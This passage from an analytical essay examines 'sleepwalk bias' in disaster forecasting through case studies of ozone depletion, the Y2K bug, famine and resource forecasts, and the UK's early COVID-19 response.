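Forecasters need to define the response as carefully as "no response", because "if governments regulate" could mean a voluntary code or a ban. Even a well-defined response can be carried out badly. If a forecast of "10% with a response" reassures officials so much that they enforce the new rules half-heartedly, the conditional forecast is still self-defeating. To prevent that, the forecaster would have to include the quality of enforcement in the condition.

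Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because only one of the conditions comes about. If people always respond, no case will ever test a forecast of "60% without a response". An activist who wants to exaggerate is therefore less likely to be caught inflating the no-response figure than inflating an outright prediction.

People often need the overall probability. An insurer setting a premium, or a family deciding whether to move away from a river, has to consider what the authorities will probably do. Somebody still has to estimate the chance of a response, and publishing the forecasts may change that chance. The remedy only makes this difficult guess visible, so readers can replace it with their own.

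### Complacency

Optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too. Suppose a reader of gloomy forecasts learns about sleepwalk bias, decides that people are 80% likely to respond, and lowers their estimate of the risk from 60% to 20%. The reader then persuades everyone else that the risk is 20%. If the chance of a response depends on how worried people are, as in the example, that chance falls to 20% and the true risk rises to 50%. The lower estimate was sound only while people were still alarmed.

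Schubert saw this danger in his own idea. He wrote that even if the bias does affect forecasts of existential risk, it would be dangerous to let this reduce efforts to prevent a catastrophe, given the enormous stakes and how few people were working on the problem. His warning is about how to act on the claim, not whether it is true. A private investor who lowers their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to correct for sleepwalk bias has almost no effect on the risk. But when researchers in a small field do the same, their own work may be a large part of the response that the lower estimate assumes.

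If forecasters frighten people too much, society wastes money and effort, but if they reassure people too much, the result may be a catastrophe that nobody can undo. This is a good reason to take more precautions than the best estimate alone would suggest, but not to raise the estimate itself, because doing both would count the same concern twice.

Low risk forecasts do not always make people relax. The essay on self-defeating predictions mentions the footballer Mohamed Salah, who still tried to score when Liverpool were favourites to win because he knew the forecast already assumed he would play as usual. Similarly, someone who reads a 20% risk as "20% provided that we all do what the forecaster expects of us" has no reason to stop working to reduce it.

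It is harder to reason like this in a large group, where each person can leave the work to others. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Hermits help when they think a common good is in danger and stop when they think others are protecting it, so a forecast that society will respond makes them complacent. The same forecast encourages trackers, who help when they think others are helping. A forecast that everyone will sleepwalk into disaster spurs hermits to act but discourages trackers, so among trackers it could be self-fulfilling.

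Research on election polls suggests that people don't always act against a forecast. Simon's 1954 paper was about voters, who might move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (the underdog effect). *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment that found evidence of a bandwagon effect and none of an underdog effect. However, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is. Voting is very different from preventing a disaster, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that people always respond to forecasts of bad outcomes in ways that prove them wrong.

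### The preparedness paradox

Successful prevention can also lead to complacency, because it makes the danger look as if it had never been real. This is called the preparedness paradox. Suppose a society faces ten dangers, each with a 60% chance of disaster without a response and 10% with one. If it responds to all of them, about one disaster happens instead of about six. Most people see only ten alarming warnings, one disaster and a large bill. If they conclude that the warnings were exaggerated and stop paying for prevention, the next ten similar dangers will produce about six disasters.

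Hindsight probably makes this worse. The psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth found that people told an event has happened tend to rate it as more probable than people do beforehand, a tendency Fischhoff named "creeping determinism". If the same is true when people learn that nothing happened, a quiet outcome will seem to have been certain all along, and the people who worked to secure it will seem to have wasted their time.

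Forecasters who were simply wrong can also use the paradox as an excuse. Anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can say that the preparations worked, as some people said about Y2K, but a false alarm would have the same outcome. Telling the two apart requires evidence from places that faced the same danger but prepared less, or measurements of the danger itself, such as the level of a pollutant before and after governments restricted it.

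## Ozone depletion: a disaster averted after a warning

Scientists can tell that ozone depletion was a real danger, not a false alarm, because they have measured the chemicals responsible and the damage they do, and have watched both change since governments acted. Ozone depletion is therefore the strongest historical evidence that people respond to disasters they can see coming.

The ozone layer lies mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) lists skin cancer, cataracts and damaged crops among the risks of losing it.

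### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with very little. Because they are so unreactive, they don't break down in the lower air, and over the years they drift up to where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a stray oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of them.

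Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, but people began to respond. Many Americans gave up aerosol sprays, and in the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway moved to ban CFCs from most spray cans. The European Community did less, capping production capacity well above what its factories were making. Meanwhile, industry found more uses for CFCs in foam, air conditioning and electronics cleaning. World production dipped but was rising again by the early 1980s.

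Manufacturers resisted further limits. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in the mid-1970s to stop if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but it maintained that the theory was unproven. Around 1980 it shelved its search for substitutes. For a while the scientific estimates seemed to support the industry. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but in 1984 it estimated only 2% to 4%. There were therefore good reasons in 1984 to predict that governments would do little more.

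In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had thinned by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "hole". Two months earlier, governments meeting in Vienna had agreed to cooperate on research but had not committed to cutting CFCs. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole, and the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out only after the signing. According to *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), governments were responding to a 1985 international assessment that had established a consensus that CFCs were a serious threat.

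Halving CFC production would only have slowed the rise of chlorine in the atmosphere, because CFCs stay there for 50 to 100 years. But in March 1988 a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

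### A world that never responded

Newman, who led NASA's ozone research, and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if Molina and Rowland had never published their warning and no government had ever restricted ozone-depleting chemicals. They used a computer model of the atmosphere in which ozone, temperature and winds all affect one another, and assumed that production of eleven of these chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974 to 2065. At that rate, production doubles about every 23 years and reaches nearly fifteen times its 1974 level by 2065.

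The table combines the team's results with the account that NASA Earth Observatory, the agency's website for general readers, gives of them.

| Simulated year | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and a hole opens every year over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic. |
| 2040 | Average ozone worldwide is as thin as scientists now require before they call it a hole. |
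| 2053–2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing. |
| 2065 | The world has lost 67% of its ozone, and the midday summer sun in temperate regions is up to three times as strong as the level now considered extreme. |

The tropical collapse surprised the team. Ozone warms the air around it by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the stratosphere. In the model, this cooling came with stronger upward winds over the tropics, and air cools further as it rises. Eventually the air there became cold enough for the kind of cloud that now forms only near the poles, and chlorine destroys ozone very quickly on the particles of those clouds.

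Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. If all the ozone overhead were brought down to ground level, 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick. In the simulation, the global average in 2065 is below 110 units. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, recorded 105 units above the South Pole on 17 October 2026, the lowest reading there that year. So the average over the whole planet and the whole year would have been about as low as that one reading.

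The assumed growth rate may be too low. CFC production had been growing by 12% to 17% a year before 1974, and an earlier study that used 5% to 7% found that global ozone loss would reach 10% as early as 1999. Growth had slowed to about 3% by the late 1980s, but by then several countries had taken CFCs out of spray cans. Without a warning, growth would probably have stayed faster for longer.

In another respect the simulation is much too pessimistic to be a prediction. People in it keep making more CFCs for decades after the sun has started to burn them in minutes. In reality, somebody would surely have investigated. Newman and colleagues did not present it as a prediction, and wrote that nobody can say how high CFC levels would have gone and that their run offers a range of levels to choose from. The 67% loss is therefore the high end of that range, and it assumes that people never respond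 at all.

A late response would still have left a lot of damage. About 60% of a gas that lasts 100 years on average is still in the air 50 years after emissions stop. If governments had acted only when the simulated loss reached 17%, people would have lived with a badly thinned ozone layer for most of a century.

### What the treaty has changed so far

The level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

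The hole itself is a noisier measure. In 2025 it was one of the smallest in decades, and WMO (2026) put the maximum mass of missing ozone more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributed this to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which enclosed a larger area of very cold air. Newman estimated that the same weather at the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole one to two million square miles (10% to 20%) larger than the actual peak. Either year's hole, taken alone, could mislead someone about whether the treaty was working.

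The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that, if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NASA now expects the Antarctic hole to recover a little later, by the 2070s (Cassella, 2026, *Earth's 2026 Ozone Hole Was One of The Largest in 48 Years*).

One cause of delay is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that governments granted this exemption on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports their findings that about 3.6% escapes and that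 use of these chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, although experts had expected it to fall. At current rates, these emissions would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, from around 2066 to around 2073. The study must define recovery differently from the assessment that gave 2040 for most of the world, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

The exemption's drafters were too confident that a problem they had left alone would shrink, a small error in the opposite direction to sleepwalk bias.

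### What forecasters expected

In 1979 scientists estimated that 15% to 18% of the ozone would disappear if CFCs added a given amount of chlorine to the stratosphere. People responded and averted most of the disaster, and the loss in the middle latitudes reached only about 5% or 6%. The smaller loss doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it applied only if CFCs added that much chlorine.

At least one scientist did expect too little of people. Richard Stolarski, a pioneer of ozone chemistry in the 1970s and a member of Newman's team, told NASA Earth Observatory, "I didn't think that the Montreal Protocol would work as well as it has". He put this down to being naive about politics. This is a direct but small example of sleepwalk bias, from one person looking back after the treaty had worked. His doubt may also have been a fair reading of the original treaty, which would have been too weak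 if governments had stopped there. To expect it to succeed, a sceptic in 1987 would have had to foresee that they would tighten it repeatedly.

Stolarski also said the simulated damage was slightly greater than he had expected. So he had underestimated both how bad the damage would be without a response and how well people would respond, and these errors partly cancel out in a forecast.

### Why governments managed to act

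Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking mostly did not apply to ozone, although in 1974 some of them seemed to.

The danger developed slowly. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and even in the simulated world the global loss in 2020 was only 17%. The response still came too late to prevent the Antarctic hole, so it should be counted as a partial failure.

Until 1985, the danger was hard to see because ozone is invisible and estimates of its loss kept changing. Scientists then found the Antarctic hole, where measured ozone fell steeply every spring, and satellite pictures soon showed it in a form anyone could understand. Without the hole, the loss would have been spread thinly over the globe and much harder to tell from natural variation. This warning was partly luck, because the hole forms only because Antarctic air gets cold enough for clouds that make chlorine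 far more destructive to ozone.

Voters understood the threat of skin cancer, and preventing it required only small changes from most people, such as switching from a spray to a roll-on deodorant. More immediate concerns were therefore less of an obstacle than they are when the remedy is expensive.

All countries share one ozone layer, so each had an incentive to free-ride on cuts made by others. But a few companies in a few rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, so a small number of governments could settle most of the matter. With climate change, by contrast, nearly everyone who burns fuel adds to the problem. The negotiators also made staying out of the treaty more costly than joining by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, giving poorer countries ten more years to comply, and setting up a fund in 1990 to help them pay for it.

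Finally, the problem was technically easier than the industry had suggested. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. The main obstacle had been that nobody would buy a more expensive gas while CFCs were legal, and the treaty removed that obstacle. Since the treaty also bound DuPont's competitors, the company had less reason to fight it. Some of the substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons, are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments extended the treaty in 2016 to cut them too. But CFCs also warm the planet, and Newman and colleagues credit the treaty with limiting climate change as well as ozone loss.

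A careful forecaster in 1974 could have known that few companies made CFCs and that people could easily do without spray cans. Nobody could have known that a hole would open over Antarctica, and few outside the industry could have judged how hard the substitutes would be to make. If there had been no hole and the substitutes had been harder to make, the same governments might have argued for another decade or two. So a forecaster who gave a treaty a modest chance in 1974 was not necessarily biased, even though governments did agree on one.

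## The Y2K bug and the famine forecasts: averted disasters or false alarms

When a predicted disaster fails to happen, either people prevented it or it was never going to happen. Ozone scientists could tell which by measuring chlorine. Most forecasters have nothing so direct to measure, so afterwards both the people who prepared and the people who dismissed the warning can feel vindicated.

An averted disaster would probably have happened if nobody had responded, whereas a false alarm warns of a disaster that would not have happened even if everyone had ignored the warning. In an averted disaster, the risk might be 60% without a response and 10% with one, while in a false alarm it might be 5% either way. A forecast of 60% would be too pessimistic in both cases, but it would show sleepwalk bias only in the first.

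Many cases fall between averted disaster and false alarm. A danger can be real but smaller than people feared, so that a tenth of the effort would have been enough. People can also remove a danger without meaning to, as when farmers plant better wheat because it earns them more.

### Two-digit years

The Y2K bug began as a way to save space. In the 1960s programmers stored data on 80-column punch cards, and computer memory was expensive, so they wrote 1965 as 65. They expected others to replace their programs long before 2000. In 2000, a program that stores years this way calculates the age of someone born in 1995 as 00 − 95, or minus 95. It also sorts 2000 before 1999 and treats a payment card that expires in 00 as long expired.

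Some Y2K errors appeared early. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's international Y2K work, mentions one in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992, Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was on file as 88.

Software bugs usually appear one at a time, but the Y2K bug could affect a great many systems at once. People worried most about embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and power stations, because nobody had a list of them and their owners often could not reprogram them.

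### What people expected

Some writers expected the Y2K bug to end modern civilisation. Officials were more careful. John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's Y2K council, warned that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they had by early 1998.

By late 1999 many forecasters were allowing for repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank had set up, predicted few serious disruptions in reports it issued from September 1999. But people who trusted the repairs at home often expected latecomers to fail. A British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Marshall Smith, a senior official at the US Department of Education, told reporters he would be very surprised if 1,000 to 1,500 of the country's 91,000 schools did not shut down (Trotter, 1999, *Many School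 Computers Still Aren’t Ready for Y2K*). Unlike Koskinen's warning, these were predictions, so they can show sleepwalk bias.

### The repairs and what broke anyway

Companies began by listing every system they owned, which many had never done. Programmers could then expand each year to four digits, which was a lasting fix but meant changing every connected program and file together. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The rule was cheaper, but a program that still used it in 2020 would have read the year as 1920. Many firms bought new systems instead. Engineers tested the results by setting clocks forward to midnight on 31 December 1999.

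The US government and American businesses spent about $100 billion on the Y2K bug. Thomas puts the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for this is thin.

On 1 January 2000 power, telephones and banks kept working almost everywhere. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as if a film had been rented for 100 years, and 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware. According to *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001), Y2K managers heard at a conference later that month that 80% of the failures had been insignificant, 16% had briefly interrupted a service and 4% had caused a significant interruption. A few did real harm. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Repairs also caused some failures, including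 a faulty fix that left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

### The evidence that repairs prevented serious failures

The best evidence comes from tests on unrepaired systems. In 1998 engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Chrysler tried the same at a car factory in 1997, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Thomas, who also audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic controllers, lists many more such failures.

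These tests show that important systems would have failed, but it is harder to say how much damage the failures would have done. The Swedish reactor stopped, as reactors should when their controls malfunction, and Chrysler's staff could presumably have forced a door. One such failure is a nuisance, but thousands on the same morning, with too few programmers to fix them, could have been much worse, and nobody could test for that.

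The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that "the level of effort was justified", based on what its members knew in 1998 and early 1999, when inaction looked too dangerous. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small, as when someone insures a house that never burns.

The committee's own evidence suggests that part of the danger was small. Early in 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of the year, testing had brought the estimate down to 0.001%. A British government report estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems, of which 140 million would have failed at the 2% rate and 70,000 at 0.001%. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and only about three of those had a fault. The feared collapse of machinery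 was therefore mostly a false alarm. Fears about billing, payroll and banking software, which uses dates constantly, were much better founded.

### People who did little and fared about as well

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that most of the Y2K effort was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) pointed to countries, firms and schools that had done little to prepare and had about as little trouble as everyone else.

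Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and most advocates of a serious effort thought its work inadequate. Italy had some glitches, including courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a century, but no serious disruption.

Small American firms did as well, though about 1.5 million of them had made no preparations. In December 1999, Koskinen was still saying that in the worst case some would go out of business (*The challenge of Y2K*, The Christian Science Monitor). But Hoover (2000) reported in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* that a government help centre for small firms took about 40 calls on the first working day of January, no more than on the days before.

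In September, 36% of school districts told the education department that some of their most important systems were not ready. On 3 January the department polled 51 districts and found all of them operating. One had trouble with a water heater and another with the dates on some old computers (Trotter, 2000, *Side Effects of ‘Y2K Bug’ Prove Benign*).

The poll is weaker evidence than it looks because it sampled only 51 districts. In September, only 4% of districts had said that important systems would still be unready on 1 January, so the sample would include about two of them. Smith's figure for the predicted closures equals 1.4% of all schools. If the same share of districts had been affected, the poll would have missed them all about half the time. Still, reporters would almost certainly have noticed a thousand closed schools.

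Quiggin also argued that the calm of 1999 should have shown everyone that the danger was small. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, as companies began to process dates in 2000. No critical system failed, so Quiggin's best estimate was zero critical failures in 2000, even without further repairs. This conclusion is too strong. If three critical failures were due in 2000, Gartner's proportions would imply about 1.6 in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 20% if failures struck independently. The quiet year was good evidence against hundreds of critical failures, but not against a handful. It was also poor evidence about embedded clocks, which Gartner expected to fail mainly at midnight on 31 December.

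Quiggin explains why sensible people would have spent so much on the Y2K bug even if the danger was modest. A manager who overspent could always say the repairs had prevented failures, while one who waited would be blamed, and in the United States probably sued, if anything broke. English-speaking countries, which rely heavily on such lawsuits, spent the most. A strong response is therefore not good evidence that the danger was large.

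### Did the latecomers borrow other people's repairs?

Defenders of the effort reply that countries like Italy had fewer computers to repair. In 1999 the United States spent $34 billion, nearly 14 times Italy's $2.5 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much it relied on technology, and got $195 a line for the United States and $97 for Italy. But the United States had already been spending for years. Its $100 billion total comes to about $580 a line, while Italy, which started late, probably spent little before 1999. Quiggin adds that a country with older machines should have had more trouble with two-digit dates. Lower dependence on computers may explain why very poor countries had few problems, but it doesn't explain why Italy had so few.

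A better reply is that latecomers benefited from work others had already done. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents, because early starters had paid to develop automatic tools. They had also published which devices were at risk, and suppliers sent customers corrected software for free. When Italy's Y2K coordinator began calling the main utilities in 1999, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with them, and apparently nobody had informed the government. Elsewhere, engineers ran plants by hand or set the clocks back.

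Quiggin replies that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have borrowed too and saved most of its A$12 billion. That seems right as advice to Australia in 1998, but it is wrong as a judgement on the whole effort, because somebody had to write the tools. Unprepared small firms had little trouble, which suggests that they did not need to repair their own computers, but they too relied on others' work, because they depended on banks and telephone companies that had repaired theirs. The firms that did nothing were probably also the ones with least to lose.

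Some failures abroad never became public. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to mention theirs, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could keep a small failure such as a wrong invoice quiet, but everyone would have noticed a national power cut.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Thomas agrees that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat. In *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, Quiggin still thought most of the spending was wasteful, but he accepted that organisations had needed to repair critical systems that relied on correct dates. Doing nothing would most likely have caused widespread, expensive disruption that people would have fixed over days or months. Schubert suggests that Y2K could have been a catastrophe, which is possible but unproven.

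Y2K provides some evidence of sleepwalk bias, mostly in the forecasts about foreign countries. The Senate committee gave four reasons why these had been too gloomy. One was poor information about how automated other countries were. The other three were underestimates of people's response: how much they would repair in the last two months of 1999, how much multinational companies would help, and how well backup plans would work. Umpleby reports that nobody at the January conference had seen more disruption than they expected. The forecasts about small firms and schools are weaker evidence, because many small firms and schools did little, as predicted, and the forecasters' main mistake was to think this would matter. Y2K was also easy to respond to, because it had a fixed date, repairs usually cost a company less than 1% of its revenue, and each company that paid for them protected itself.

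### Malthus and Ehrlich on famine

Famine forecasts are harder to judge than Y2K warnings because nobody can test a future harvest the way programmers could test a computer, by setting its clock forward. In 1798 Malthus argued that population, if unchecked, would double every 25 years, while food could at best increase by the same fixed amount in each such period. If both started at one unit, after 200 years there would be 256 units of people and nine of food. Population can't exceed its food supply for long, so something must hold it down. Malthus divided the checks on population into those that raise the death rate, such as hunger, disease and war, and those that lower the birth rate, such as late marriage.

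Malthus's claim is conditional, and its arithmetic is correct. He did not forecast a great famine on a particular date, so the absence of one does not refute him. His assumption about food was wrong. Since 1961 the world's grain harvest has more than tripled, while its population has multiplied by about two and a half. Birth rates have also fallen as people became richer, whereas Malthus expected plentiful food to mean more children. Few of the farmers and parents behind these changes were responding to Malthus, so his mistake has little to do with sleepwalk bias.

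In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat-eating countries would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. About ten years later the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way, although he had commercial and scientific reasons to look for one regardless of the warning. Crookes was roughly right about the danger and expected people to avert it.

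In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted unconditionally that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in that decade killed a few million, so the prediction was badly wrong, but his population figures were not the reason. World population was then growing by about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years, and it doubled in about 44.

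Ehrlich's main error was about food. Plant breeders, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, had been developing high-yield wheat in Mexico since the 1940s. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Governments and foundations paid for much of this work because they feared hunger, so it was a deliberate response to a real danger. The work began before Ehrlich's book came out, so his warning didn't prompt it.

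Ehrlich's phrase about crash programs means he expected people to try to prevent famine and fail, so his error was not sleepwalk bias in the strict sense. The remedy already existed in 1968, and he mainly misjudged how fast it would spread. Forecasters can make that particular mistake only when a remedy is already known.

### *The Limits to Growth* and a bet about metals

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In its standard run, the world carries on as before until industry and population collapse in the twenty-first century. In other runs, people limit births and industrial growth, and the model settles into a steady state. The runs are conditional forecasts, and Meadows and her colleagues said that they were not making exact predictions.

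Readers often took them as predictions anyway, partly because of a table showing how long resources would last. If known reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* each year, they will last only:

years = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For oil, *s* was 31 years and *r* was 3.9%, which gives 20 years. Five times as much oil would last 50 years rather than 100, because use keeps growing. The mathematics is sound, and it shows why large new discoveries delay depletion by less than people expect. But known reserves are only what companies have found and can sell at a profit, so the figure changes with the price. Economists criticised the model for not representing prices explicitly.

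The world did not run out of oil in 1992, mainly because of ordinary markets and new technology. That is weak evidence for or against the standard run, because its collapse comes later.

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the basket's price fell by more than half. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

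Simon was right that growing demand doesn't necessarily make metals scarce, but he was also lucky in his bet with Ehrlich. Prices were high in 1980 after a boom, and a producers' agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods in the twentieth century found that Ehrlich would have won more than half the time. Neither the original bet nor the reruns are much evidence about famine, because higher metal prices don't cause people to starve.

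People can help avert a shortage without meaning to. A miner who opens a new pit because copper is expensive isn't trying to avert a disaster, but a forecaster who ignores the miner will still be too gloomy. This error resembles sleepwalk bias, and Schubert's point about extrapolating trends covers it well. The lesson applies to dangers that raise prices as they approach. If a danger raises no prices until it arrives, nobody profits from heading it off.

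### Comparing places that acted with places that did not

The best general way to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm is to compare similar places that did and did not act. Suppose a hundred towns raise their flood walls before a storm and a hundred similar towns don't. If the storm floods two towns in the first group and forty in the second, the danger was real and the higher walls worked. If it floods two in each group, raising the walls was unnecessary, at least for that storm.

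Comparing countries that spent heavily on Y2K repairs with those that spent little works only if they faced the same danger and did not benefit from each other's repairs. Y2K met the first condition fairly well but not the second, because the countries that spent little were protected by repairs made elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows that one more country's spending would have achieved little once the others had paid, but not what would have happened if nobody had paid.

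For famine, the closest comparison is between Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Grain yields in much of Asia more than doubled between the 1960s and the 1990s as the new seeds spread. In sub-Saharan Africa, where few farmers adopted them, yields rose far less and food output per person fell during the 1970s. Many people there went hungry, which suggests that Asia would have been in serious trouble without the new seeds. But the region's population kept growing and no collapse on Ehrlich's scale followed, because farmers cleared more land and governments imported grain, some of it from countries that had raised their own yields. Africa also differs from Asia in rainfall, roads and irrigation, any of which could account for part of the gap in yields.

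## COVID-19: weak early action and a strong later reaction

The COVID-19 pandemic is a more direct test of sleepwalk bias than Y2K or famine, because the danger was clearly real and people's reactions were visible week by week. Governments in Europe and North America did little for most of the first two months after the warnings from China. Then, in about two weeks of March 2020, they closed schools, restaurants and borders and told hundreds of millions of people to stay at home. The pandemic therefore offers evidence both for the view that people sleepwalk into disasters and for the view that forecasters underestimate how people respond.

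### The lost month

Britain has an unusually detailed record of the first period because a public inquiry has spent years examining it. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Baroness Hallett, published a report in November 2025 on how the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their decisions. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the day, she summed up their response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

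By the end of January 2020, scientists advising the UK's governments knew that the virus had spread from China, where it was making far more people seriously ill than official figures showed. Ministers had heard that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a local blog post that reproduces the inquiry report's executive summary, describes how little they did in response. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's crisis committee until 2 March. Neither that committee nor the UK Cabinet met during the school holidays in mid-February. The Welsh Cabinet paid the virus no attention before 25 February, and in late February ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland were still discussing it under "any other business".

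Hallett puts Johnson's slowness down partly to optimism that the threat would come to nothing and partly to earlier disease scares that had faded. Officials also wrongly assured him that the country was well prepared. The danger was hard to see. On 3 March the UK had 39 confirmed cases, but it was testing so few people that the true number was certainly much higher. This was sleepwalking, since experts had pointed out the danger, and two of Schubert's five conditions for it, speed and poor visibility, were clearly present.

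On 13 March the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, and that the health service would be overwhelmed even if people with symptoms isolated themselves. The government advised everyone to reduce social contact on 16 March, closed schools and pubs on 20 March, and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March.

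### A wrong guess about the public

One reason for the delay was a forecast of how people would behave. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, worried that the public would not keep to restrictions for long. The government had also based its plan on pandemic influenza and assumed that it could slow the virus but not stop it. If a wave of infections is inevitable, it makes some sense to save restrictions for the weeks when hospitals will be busiest, especially if people will tolerate them only briefly. SAGE advised waiting until nearer the peak.

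This worry became known as "behavioural fatigue". The inquiry's executive summary says it had "no grounding in behavioural science" and calls it damaging. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* names Whitty among those who promoted the idea, but also quotes Robert West, a behavioural scientist who advised SAGE, as saying that the term did not come from his group. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of her report, uses behavioural fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable.

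In *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, the mathematician Christina Pagel recalls that hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions. She cites a large study in which 97% of people followed most of the rules during the first lockdown, and more than 80% did so until the rules ended. These figures are self-reported and so probably too high, but they don't suggest that the public gave up after a few weeks.

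A government that fears its citizens will tire of a long lockdown should start early. Suppose infections double every three and a half days without restrictions and halve every two weeks under a lockdown. Waiting one week multiplies infections by four, and the lockdown must then last four weeks longer to bring them back down. Fatigue is a reason to wait only if the wave cannot be stopped, and the first lockdown showed that it could.

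Oliver (2020), in *separating behavioural science from the herd*, defends a weaker version of the idea, that people will eventually find a strict lockdown hard to follow. The fall from 97% to somewhere above 80% is consistent with that, but it took many months, and the argument in March 2020 was about a few weeks.

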